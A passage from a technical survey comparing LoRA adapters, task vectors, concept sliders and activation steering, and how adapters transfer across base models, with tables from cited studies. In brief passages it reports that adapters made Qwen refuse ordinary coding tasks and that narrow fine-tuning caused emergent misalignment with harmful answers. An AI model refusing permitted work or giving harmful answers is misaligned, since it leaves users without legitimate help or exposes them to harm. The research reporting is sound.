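The last row is the closest this study comes to a comparison with full fine-tuning. Without the rank limit, the edit was weaker and disturbed the picture more. A different coefficient would probably not reverse this result, because strengthening the edit would also disturb the picture more. However, the comparison covers only one attribute, and training without the rank limit may have overfitted. The choice of training prompts did more than the rank limit to prevent changes in race and gender.

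The sliders are precise partly because Gandikota and colleagues set the coefficient to 0 for the first denoising steps, so the original model fixes the layout before the adapter acts. Switching the adapter on later preserved more of the picture but weakened the edit. *FreeSliders* (2025), which presents a training-free alternative, uses the same delay in its version of the LoRA sliders and places the adapters only in attention matrices.

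For attributes that are hard to put into words, Gandikota and colleagues trained an adapter, called a slider, on pairs of pictures. The slider learns to produce one picture of each pair at a positive coefficient and the other at a negative one. Applying a negative coefficient is safer here than subtracting an ordinary task vector, because training covered both directions. A slider for eye size increased the average eye area smoothly, up to 2.75 times.

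*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter controlled mainly by its sign, with one sign switching the lights in a picture on and the other switching them off. The method runs the model with the adapter at $+s$ and $-s$ to find the direction between the two states. Comparing opposite strengths helps because the curvature cancels out. In the earlier example of $w^2$, half the difference between +16 and −8 is 12, which is what the tangent line predicts for a step of 2.

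Sliders for image quality did well in two user tests. Raters saw distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, but in only 22% of 150 made with a slider for realistic hands. In 80% of 250 pairs, most participants found the picture made with a general "repair" slider more realistic than the original. However, FID, a standard automatic measure of image quality, improved when the repair slider ran in reverse, so relying on FID alone would have favoured the wrong direction.

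Gandikota and colleagues also applied up to 50 sliders at once and report no loss of quality. Their evidence is mainly example pictures, so it is hard to compare with the measured losses from merging six or eight adapters. They also did not test whether a slider affects prompts unrelated to its attribute.

### Directions among 65,000 adapters

It is also possible to find a control direction by comparing many existing adapters. The researchers behind *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) trained about 65,000 rank-1 LoRA adapters for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each adapter taught the model to draw one synthetic person. They then looked for directions in three steps:

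1. Write the roughly 100,000 numbers of each adapter as one vector.
2. Find the 1,000 directions in which the 65,000 vectors vary most, and describe each adapter by its position along them.
3. Use labels such as "beard" or "no beard" to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of adapters. The direction $n$ perpendicular to the boundary is the edit.

Adding $\alpha n$ to an adapter makes the model generate the same person with more of the attribute. This is close to task analogy because the fitted direction $n$ is essentially the difference between the two groups' average adapters, adjusted for how the adapters' weights vary together.

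The researchers compared these directions with text-based sliders on people whose adapters they had held out. Identity measures how similar the face is before and after the edit, so higher is better. The other columns use the same kinds of measure as before.

| Edit | Identity, slider | Identity, direction | Effect, slider | Effect, direction | Image change, slider | Image change, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
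| Gender | 0.33 | 0.45 | 3.50 | 4.13 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Chubby | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.21 | 2.16 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The directions preserved identity better than the sliders in all three cases, and their effect was about as strong or stronger. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because they came from adapters that encode people, while the sliders were learned from the general model. The directions also depend on a very large collection of labelled adapters.

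The edits add to the LoRA factors, not to their product. If $n_B$ and $n_A$ are the parts of $n$ that belong to each factor, the new weight change is

$$(B + \alpha n_B)(A + \alpha n_A) = BA + \alpha(Bn_A + n_BA) + \alpha^2 n_Bn_A.$$

The same edit therefore changes the weights differently for each person, and doubling $\alpha$ doesn't exactly double the change. The method also needs the factors to have comparable meanings across adapters, which LoRA training doesn't guarantee. Simple boundaries still worked, which suggests that the factors were reasonably well aligned.

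Another experiment supports the idea that these directions capture real structure. An ordinary rank-1 adapter trained on a single photograph had an identity score of 0.43. Restricting training to combinations of the main directions raised the score to 0.64, close to the 0.69 of adapters trained on several photographs.

Attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, can end up in the same direction, though their directions became less similar as the number of adapters grew. The study doesn't include fully fine-tuned models, and the evidence that an edit leaves other people and scenery unchanged comes mostly from example pictures. The approach also worked in examples with dog breeds and types of car.

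### Rank-1 adapters and steering vectors

Activation steering usually adds the same vector whatever the input. A rank-1 adapter also adds a fixed direction, but the amount depends on the input. Its weight change is $BA$, where $B$ is a column and $A$ a row, so for an input $x$ it adds

$$BAx = (Ax)\,B,$$

and $Ax$ is a single number. Take $A = (1, -1)$ and $B = (1, 2)^\top$, and compare the adapter with a steering vector of $(1, 2)$.

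| Input | Ax | Added by the adapter | Added by the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3 | (3, 6) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | −1 | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |

If the direction $(1, 2)$ makes a reply more formal, the steering vector makes every reply more formal by the same amount. The adapter makes the first reply more formal by three times that amount and the third less formal. Doubling the coefficient doubles all the adapter's effects, and reversing its sign makes the first reply less formal and the third more formal.

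The two methods have nearly the same effect when $Ax$ is nearly the same for all inputs. With a rank above one, the direction of the change can depend on the input as well as its size, because the adapter can add a different mixture of the columns of $B$ for each input.

Rank-1 adapters also appear in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust this effect is, uses a setup from earlier work with a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If an adapter this small can cause the effect, then a change along one direction at one place in the network is enough to alter behaviour on many subjects.

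A low-rank update isn't necessarily weak. *An Emergent Mirage* lists $\alpha = 256$ for the rank-1 adapter and $\alpha = 64$ for a second setup with rank-32 adapters in all the targeted matrices. Under the usual $\alpha/r$ rule, the updates are multiplied by 256 and 2 respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the setups also differ in learning rate and in the number of adapted matrices. Both use LoRA, so neither shows how full fine-tuning compares. The experiments change behaviour through successive rounds of fine-tuning and don't test whether scaling or reversing the adapter would control it.

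### Does the amount need to depend on the input?

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a change to activations can imitate a change to weights. The feed-forward part of most recent language models computes

$$W_d\big(\phi(W_gh) \odot W_uh\big),$$

where $h$ is its input and $\phi$ a nonlinear function. For small changes, shifting $h$ has much the same kind of effect as changing $W_g$ or $W_u$. It can't imitate every change to $W_d$. If one row of $W_d$ contains only zeros, for example, that entry of the output is zero whatever the input, but fine-tuning $W_d$ can make it nonzero. Shifting the output after the feed-forward part avoids this limit.

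Adila and colleagues therefore edit the activations at the end of each layer, where the model has combined the outputs of attention and the feed-forward part with the layer's input. Their edits either depend on the activations, as in $h + W_2W_1h$, or add one fixed vector per layer. Comparing the fixed vector with a rank-1 edit shows how much it helps to let the amount added vary with the activations. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six tasks that include yes-or-no questions, common sense and mathematics.

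| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-1 edit | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Varying the amount helped in three of the four models, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. In Llama-3.2-1B it made little difference on average, because a loss on one common-sense task offset gains on most of the others. Even the fixed vectors came fairly close to full fine-tuning. Much of what a model needs for these tasks may therefore not depend on fine distinctions between inputs.

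The comparison is careful in giving each method its own learning rate and averaging results over five runs. But it measures accuracy on trained tasks, at the strength used in training, and doesn't test traits or unrelated abilities. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the rank-8 edits averaged 0.9 points below it, which contradicts Adila and colleagues' claim that their edits consistently beat LoRA.

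Their theory also shows that neither kind of change can fully replace the other. Suppose a layer outputs $x + F(x)$. Changing the weights that follow $F$ can give $x + 2F(x)$ but can't change the $x$ term, while rescaling the layer's output can give $3x + 3F(x)$ but scales both terms equally. Getting $3x + 2F(x)$ generally takes both changes.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that activation steering is a distinct form of adaptation because it makes local, reversible changes without updating parameters. Reversibility distinguishes steering less clearly from LoRA than from full fine-tuning, because removing a separately stored LoRA adapter also restores the original model.

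### Converting adapters into steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn trained LoRA adapters into fixed steering vectors. Let $h(x, s)$ be the activations at some layer when adapter $k$ has strength $s_k$. The method measures how fast the activations change as each strength rises from zero, and averages this rate over many prompts:

$$v_k = \text{mean}_x\left[\frac{\partial h(x, s)}{\partial s_k}\bigg|_{s=0}\right].$$

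To apply several styles at once, the user adds $\sum_k s_kv_k$ to the activations.

This conversion is inexact because it ignores the curvature of the model's response and uses an average in place of an amount that depends on the prompt. The error from ignoring curvature can grow with the square of the strength. In the rank-1 example, the three values of $Ax$ average 1, so the conversion gives exactly the steering vector $(1, 2)$, which has the wrong sign for the third input. If the values had averaged zero, the vector would have been zero, even though the adapter changes the output.

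Kunda and colleagues trained three rank-8 adapters for each of three models. One made the model answer through an elaborate analogy, another made it use bullet points, and the third made it write in ornate, archaic language. They tested all eight combinations of adapters switched on or off, with 100 prompts each. They used trained classifiers to measure how often replies showed each style that was switched on.

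The next table gives the average over the three styles, in percent. The first column of results shows plain addition of the adapters, and the last shows the best of five existing steering methods for each model.

| Model | Adapters added | Converted vectors, all layers | Converted vectors, one layer | Best other steering method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 25.4 |
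| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 31.3 |

Converting the adapters to vectors preserved most of their effect in Qwen but only about half in the other two models. The vectors beat other steering methods by a wide margin in Qwen but barely beat them in the other models, so their higher overall average comes mainly from Qwen.

The loss also depended on the style. In Mistral, adding the adapters produced analogies in 77.5% of the replies that should have had them, but the all-layer vectors produced them in only 0.3%. The rate for bullet points fell less, from 91.2% to 64.1%. An analogy has to fit the subject, so producing one may depend more on changes that vary with the prompt. This can't fully explain the loss, because Qwen kept most of its analogies. The scores for bullet points may also include replies that would have had them anyway, since even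 the weakest steering methods scored 21% or more on that style in every model.

To improve the conversion, Kunda and colleagues trained an extra low-rank correction for each combination of adapters. For two adapters, the merged update becomes

$$s_1\Delta W_1 + s_2\Delta W_2 + \eta\,s_1s_2R.$$

The correction $R$ has no effect unless both adapters are active, so it can counteract their interaction without changing what either does alone. It raised the average for single-layer vectors by 9.3 points in Qwen, but by only 1.8 in Mistral and 0.2 in Gemma.

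### Adding style adapters

The same experiments are a useful test of merging for style control. The table shows averages across the three models and three styles. These averages include replies with only one style switched on, so they don't only measure how well styles combine.

| Merging method | Replies with the requested style |
|---|---|
| Plain addition with trained corrections | 79.9% |
| DARE | 78.5% |
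| Plain addition | 78.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 77.8% |
| KnOTS with TIES | 64.6% |
| TIES | 60.9% |

Plain addition worked about as well as anything else, and TIES did much worse. This is probably because TIES averages the entries that survive trimming, which makes its update weaker than the sum. DARE deleted 90% of the entries here and enlarged the rest. Most of the remaining positions therefore contain a change from only one adapter, and the averaging in DARE-TIES barely weakens it. Tuning the coefficient for each method might remove much of the difference.

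The classifiers check only the style of a reply, so an ornate but wrong answer counts as a success. Kunda and colleagues report no results for full fine-tuning or for unrelated abilities. Their work shows that a few style adapters can combine well by addition, but not how much accuracy is lost.

### Strength and side effects

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the coefficient and measured both the trait and the quality of the reply. They compared LoRA and steering vectors with what they call local weight fine-tuning, which trains only the last matrix of a feed-forward block. That matrix can change without a rank limit, but the rest of the model stays frozen, so the comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

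For each prompt, they took one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, the two measures are

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2 but utility falls to −2.2. The model now favours the trait more strongly, but is much less likely to give either answer.

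For all three methods, preference rose almost linearly at small coefficients, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell in both directions. The near-linear rise around zero agrees with the tangent approximation.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, mostly with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants, so it could fit well even if the explanation were wrong. Utility is also an imperfect measure of quality because it counts only the two reference answers, so it falls when the model writes a different but equally good one.

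They also had a language model judge replies on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The overall score combines the presence of the concept, the fluency of the reply, and how well it follows the instruction. The table gives results for ordinary supervised training, scored on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Score | Unmodified | One full matrix | LoRA | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
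| Gemma-2-9B | Concept | 0.48 | 1.66 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| | Overall | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Concept | 0.45 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| | Overall | 0.47 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |

In Qwen, the three methods produced the target concept about equally strongly, but overall quality was lower for the methods with more trainable parameters. This fits the idea that a restricted update has fewer side effects. Gemma did not show the same pattern, and ten concepts are too few to be conclusive. On a separate test of psychopathic tendencies, all three trained methods raised the share of answers matching the target trait from 50% to at least 97%, too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

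Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap in Qwen with a different training objective, which kept both reference answers likely while favouring the one with the trait. Qwen's overall scores rose to 1.43 for the full matrix, 1.64 for LoRA and 1.65 for the steering vector. In Gemma, all three scored between 1.62 and 1.65. The judge scored fluency and instruction-following only on the steering prompts, so a loss of mathematical or factual ability could have gone unnoticed.

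## Applying an adapter to a different base model

Almost all the experiments so far added each update to the base model it was trained on. A developer may instead want to add it to a fine-tuned version of that base, such as the instruction-following model, to a new release in the same family, or to a model with the same shape from a separate pretraining run. The update has the right dimensions in all three cases, but it may not have the same effect.

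### Why an update depends on its base model

The hidden units of a neural network have no natural order. Take two networks with two inputs and two hidden units that compute $f(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$, with these weights:

$$\text{Old: } W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{New: } W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

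The new network is the old one with its hidden units swapped. Both compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, so both give 5 for the input (2, 1).

Suppose fine-tuning the old network strengthens its response to the first input, with $\Delta W_2 = (1, 0)$. The output for (2, 1) rises to 7. Adding the same change to the new network strengthens its response to the second input instead, and the output is 6. The new network needs the change $(0, 1)$.

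In general, if a matrix $P$ reorders the hidden units, the weights become $PW_1$ and $W_2P^\top$, and the updates must change in the same way:

$$\Delta W_1 \rightarrow P\,\Delta W_1, \qquad \Delta W_2 \rightarrow \Delta W_2P^\top.$$

LoRA has this problem too. It affects the product $BA$ itself, unlike the non-uniqueness of the factors. Separately trained networks also differ in more than the order of their units, so an exact correction may not exist.

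### Moving an update to an instruction-tuned model

Many developers release a pretrained base model together with an instruction-tuned version. If instruction tuning made the change $\Delta_I$, adding a task vector $\tau$ to the tuned model gives

$$\theta_0 + \Delta_I + \tau.$$

This is ordinary addition of two task vectors on one shared base. The hidden units should largely keep their functions, because instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the relative gap between the two sets of weights:

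$$\sigma = \frac{\sum|W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{instruct}}|}{\sum|W_{\text{base}}| + \sum|W_{\text{instruct}}|}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 0.016. Weights of 0.50 and 0.52 would give about 0.02.

They then fine-tuned base models on 2,000 general instruction examples, with full fine-tuning and with rank-128 LoRA, and added the updates to the instruction-tuned versions. For comparison, they trained the instruction-tuned models directly. The table gives the change in score, in points, relative to the untouched instruction-tuned model, averaged over seven Qwen and Llama models.

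| Benchmarks | Full, trained directly | LoRA, trained directly | Full, moved from base | LoRA, moved from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.1 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Code | +0.1 | −1.3 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

On average, LoRA updates transferred at least as well as full fine-tuning updates, although the differences were small and varied between models. For both methods, transferring an update from the base model to the instruction-tuned model worked better than training the instruction-tuned model directly, probably because direct training on so few examples disturbed what the model had already learned.

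Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with rank-64 LoRA in *GIFT*. They trained adapters on either 2,000 mathematics solutions or 10,000 medical questions. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five mathematics benchmarks or three medical ones.

| Instruction-tuned model and subject | Unmodified | LoRA trained directly | LoRA moved from base | LoRA moved after guided training |
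|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

The moved adapter helped the weaker models slightly but lowered the scores of all six sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, by 8.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and about 2 points at 14 and 32 billion. Ruan and colleagues attribute the loss to updates incompatible with the instruction-tuned model. The training data is at least as likely a cause, because training Qwen2.5-7B directly on the same solutions almost halved its score. Wu and colleagues found that a moved LoRA update improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 1.6 points in mathematics, though on different benchmarks.

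Guided training multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigns to it, so the adapter learns less from unlikely tokens. This weighting improved every result in the table. With probabilities from the base model instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0%. The guidance therefore helps partly by reducing the influence of unlikely tokens, whichever model the probabilities come from.

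Results also depend on how strongly each part is added. *RE-Adapt* (2024) adds both an adapter and the weight change from instruction tuning to the base model, and reports better results when both are scaled down. In Ruan and colleagues' mathematics tests, however, coefficients of 0.5 lowered the Llama-3.1-8B score to 10.3%, from 18.0% when both were added at full strength.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) moved LoRA adapters that change behaviour rather than skills, including resistance to misuse, from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the moved adapters performed about as well as adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned version. The directly trained adapters resisted multi-turn attacks better, especially in Qwen, but some of them also made Qwen refuse ordinary coding tasks.

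### A new release in the same family

Full weight changes can still work when added to a modestly different release of the base model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) added the whole instruction-tuning change from Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the Llama 3.0 change | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
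|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The update made a base model follow instructions well. In mathematics, the updated model performed about as well as Llama 3.0 Instruct, which scored 81.1% and 28.8% on the two tests. A developer who reuses an old update therefore shouldn't expect the improvements from the newer instruction tuning.

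Weight changes from tuning on a single language can also transfer. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. For Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the tuned Llama 3.0, and adding the weight change didn't help.

To see how far apart two versions can be for an update to transfer, they fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics examples. The first three checkpoints came from general pretraining and the last two from a later stage with more carefully selected data. The table shows the results of adding each update to the last checkpoint.

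| Update added to the fifth checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From the first | 19.6% |
| From the second | 17.3% |
| From the third | 70.3% |
| From the fourth | 77.1% |
| Its own | 75.5% |

The fourth checkpoint's update worked slightly better than the model's own, while updates from the first two were very harmful. All five checkpoints come from the same model's training, so a random reordering of units probably didn't cause the harm. Further pretraining can evidently change the weights so much that an old update no longer works. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning mixtures of their weights also perform well. They added the updates at full strength, so smaller coefficients might have reduced the harm.

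Lin and colleagues did not test LoRA, and the evidence for adapters in this case is thinner. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, PortLLM, that adds old LoRA weights unchanged to an updated model. *ReLoRA* argues that this can miss interactions between the adapter and the changes in the base model, and instead retrains the adapter using both. In an image-generation example from *LoRA-X* (2025), a style adapter lost its style when moved unchanged to another version of Stable Diffusion, but the paper's own adapters kept it. Those adapters only strengthen or weaken features already in the base model, which may be more likely to exist in both versions.

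Models that share a family name may not have matching matrices. *Heirloom* (2026), which studies personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade to a model with fewer layers, a different vocabulary, and a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its layers. Many of the old adapter's matrices have no counterpart in the new model, so a developer can't add them to it.

### Reordering units in separately pretrained models

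If two models differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering the update should help. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tried this with full task vectors and two CLIP ViT-B/16 models pretrained on different data. Their method, TransFusion, first pairs attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, by comparing the singular values of their matrices, which don't change when rows or columns are reordered. It then matches units within each pair of heads and applies the resulting order to the task vector, without using any data.

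| Task | New model alone | Change after plain addition | Change after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Reordering prevented the damage but transferred little of the skill. On every task except textures, the fine-tuned source model's accuracy was above 95%, while the new model's stayed below 55% even with the reordered update.

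### Orthogonal alignment

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera allow rotations as well as reordering, and they learn them from examples. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, moved task vectors between two ViT-B/32 models with different pretraining data. For each task and layer, they replace the update with

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = U^\top\,\Delta W_{\text{old}}\,U,$$

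where $U$ is approximately orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Swapping two units is a simple case:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An exactly orthogonal $U$ preserves the norm, or length, of the update because multiplying by $U$ on the right rotates each row and multiplying by $U^\top$ on the left rotates each column. Both multiplications are reversible, so the rank also stays the same, and a rank-16 LoRA update remains rank 16.

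Each $U$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. Training then adjusts $U$ so that the model correctly classifies 100 labelled images per dataset, with a penalty on $\|U^\top U - I\|^2$ to keep $U$ close to orthogonal. The other weights stay fixed. The table gives average accuracy in percent after adding the vectors for eight tasks. The target model scored 51.8% without them.

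| Task vectors | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 51.9 | 69.9 |
| Attention matrices only | 51.5 | 71.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | Not reported | 41.6 |

The LoRA vectors had almost no effect without alignment, but with it they raised accuracy by 18 points, mainly on tasks where the target model was weak. Accuracy on satellite photographs rose from 47% to 86%, while accuracy on car models fell from 74% to 67%.

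The vectors from full fine-tuning did worse than the unmodified model even after alignment. Kawamoto and colleagues suggest that full updates contain more noise and require aligning too many matrices at once. They also say they trained the full vectors on only a few examples per task, so the result is weak evidence that LoRA transfers better than full fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the old update. An orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix has 294,528 free parameters, twelve times as many as a rank-16 LoRA update to a matrix of that size, and each task has its own set of them, so the alignment can learn much of the task from the labelled images. Fine-tuning the target model on the same images, without any transferred vectors, gave 72.9%, slightly better than either aligned version. Aligning random updates with the same norm and rank would show whether the original training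 matters.

### Adding adapters from several base models

Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, tested whether one adapter file could work on several base models without any alignment. They trained a separate rank-16 adapter for the same task on each of seven CLIP ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining data. They then added the sum of the seven weight changes to every model. The table gives the average over the seven models and eight image tasks.

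| Added to each base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.85% |
| Its own adapter | 90.34% |
| The sum of all seven adapters | 90.06% |
| The sum of the other six adapters | 59.91% |
| One rank-16 adapter trained on all seven models together | 89.34% |

The sum of the adapters improved every model on every task and worked almost as well as each model's own adapter. But it had practically no effect on a model when that model's own adapter was left out and only the other six were summed. The method therefore lets one file hold adapters for different models, but it doesn't transfer a skill to a new model.

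Watanabe and colleagues suggest that each base model responds mainly to its own adapter. The average absolute cosine similarity between adapters for different base models was 0.0013. Adapters trained on the same base and task with different random seeds had a similarity of 0.42, so random starting values alone don't explain the near-zero similarity across base models. The jointly trained adapter's success shows that one low-rank update can work for all seven models, but training adapters separately doesn't produce one.

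The foreign LoRA adapters did almost no harm here, whereas plain addition of full updates lowered the score of Rinaldi and colleagues' model by up to 22 points. Low rank may be part of the reason. A rank-16 update responds to at most 16 of 768 input directions, and activations in an unrelated model may have only small components along them. But the LoRA adapters also changed only the query and value matrices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

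The combined file saves no space, since the sum can have rank 112. Storing the summed matrices instead of their factors takes about 3.4 times as much space as seven separate adapters. Watanabe and colleagues did not test whether compressing the sum to rank 16 would preserve its accuracy.

### Models of different shapes

If the matrices have different sizes, a developer has to convert the adapter first. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this without training data, using singular value decompositions to match the main directions of the two models' weights. The paper reports successful transfer among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

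Ramp Labs, a company reporting on its own method in *PorTAL*, trained a short vector for each task and a network that turns this vector into LoRA factors. For a new base model, it kept the vectors and the network fixed and trained a small additional part on labelled examples, instead of moving an existing adapter.

For comparison, Ramp Labs also transferred an existing adapter to Qwen3-8B with its own implementation of Cross-LoRA. The transferred adapter scored 0.685, compared with 0.667 for the unmodified model and 0.795 for a LoRA trained directly on Qwen3-8B. Its score was 86% of the direct adapter's, which alone would make the transfer look successful, but it kept only 14% of the direct adapter's gain over the unmodified model.
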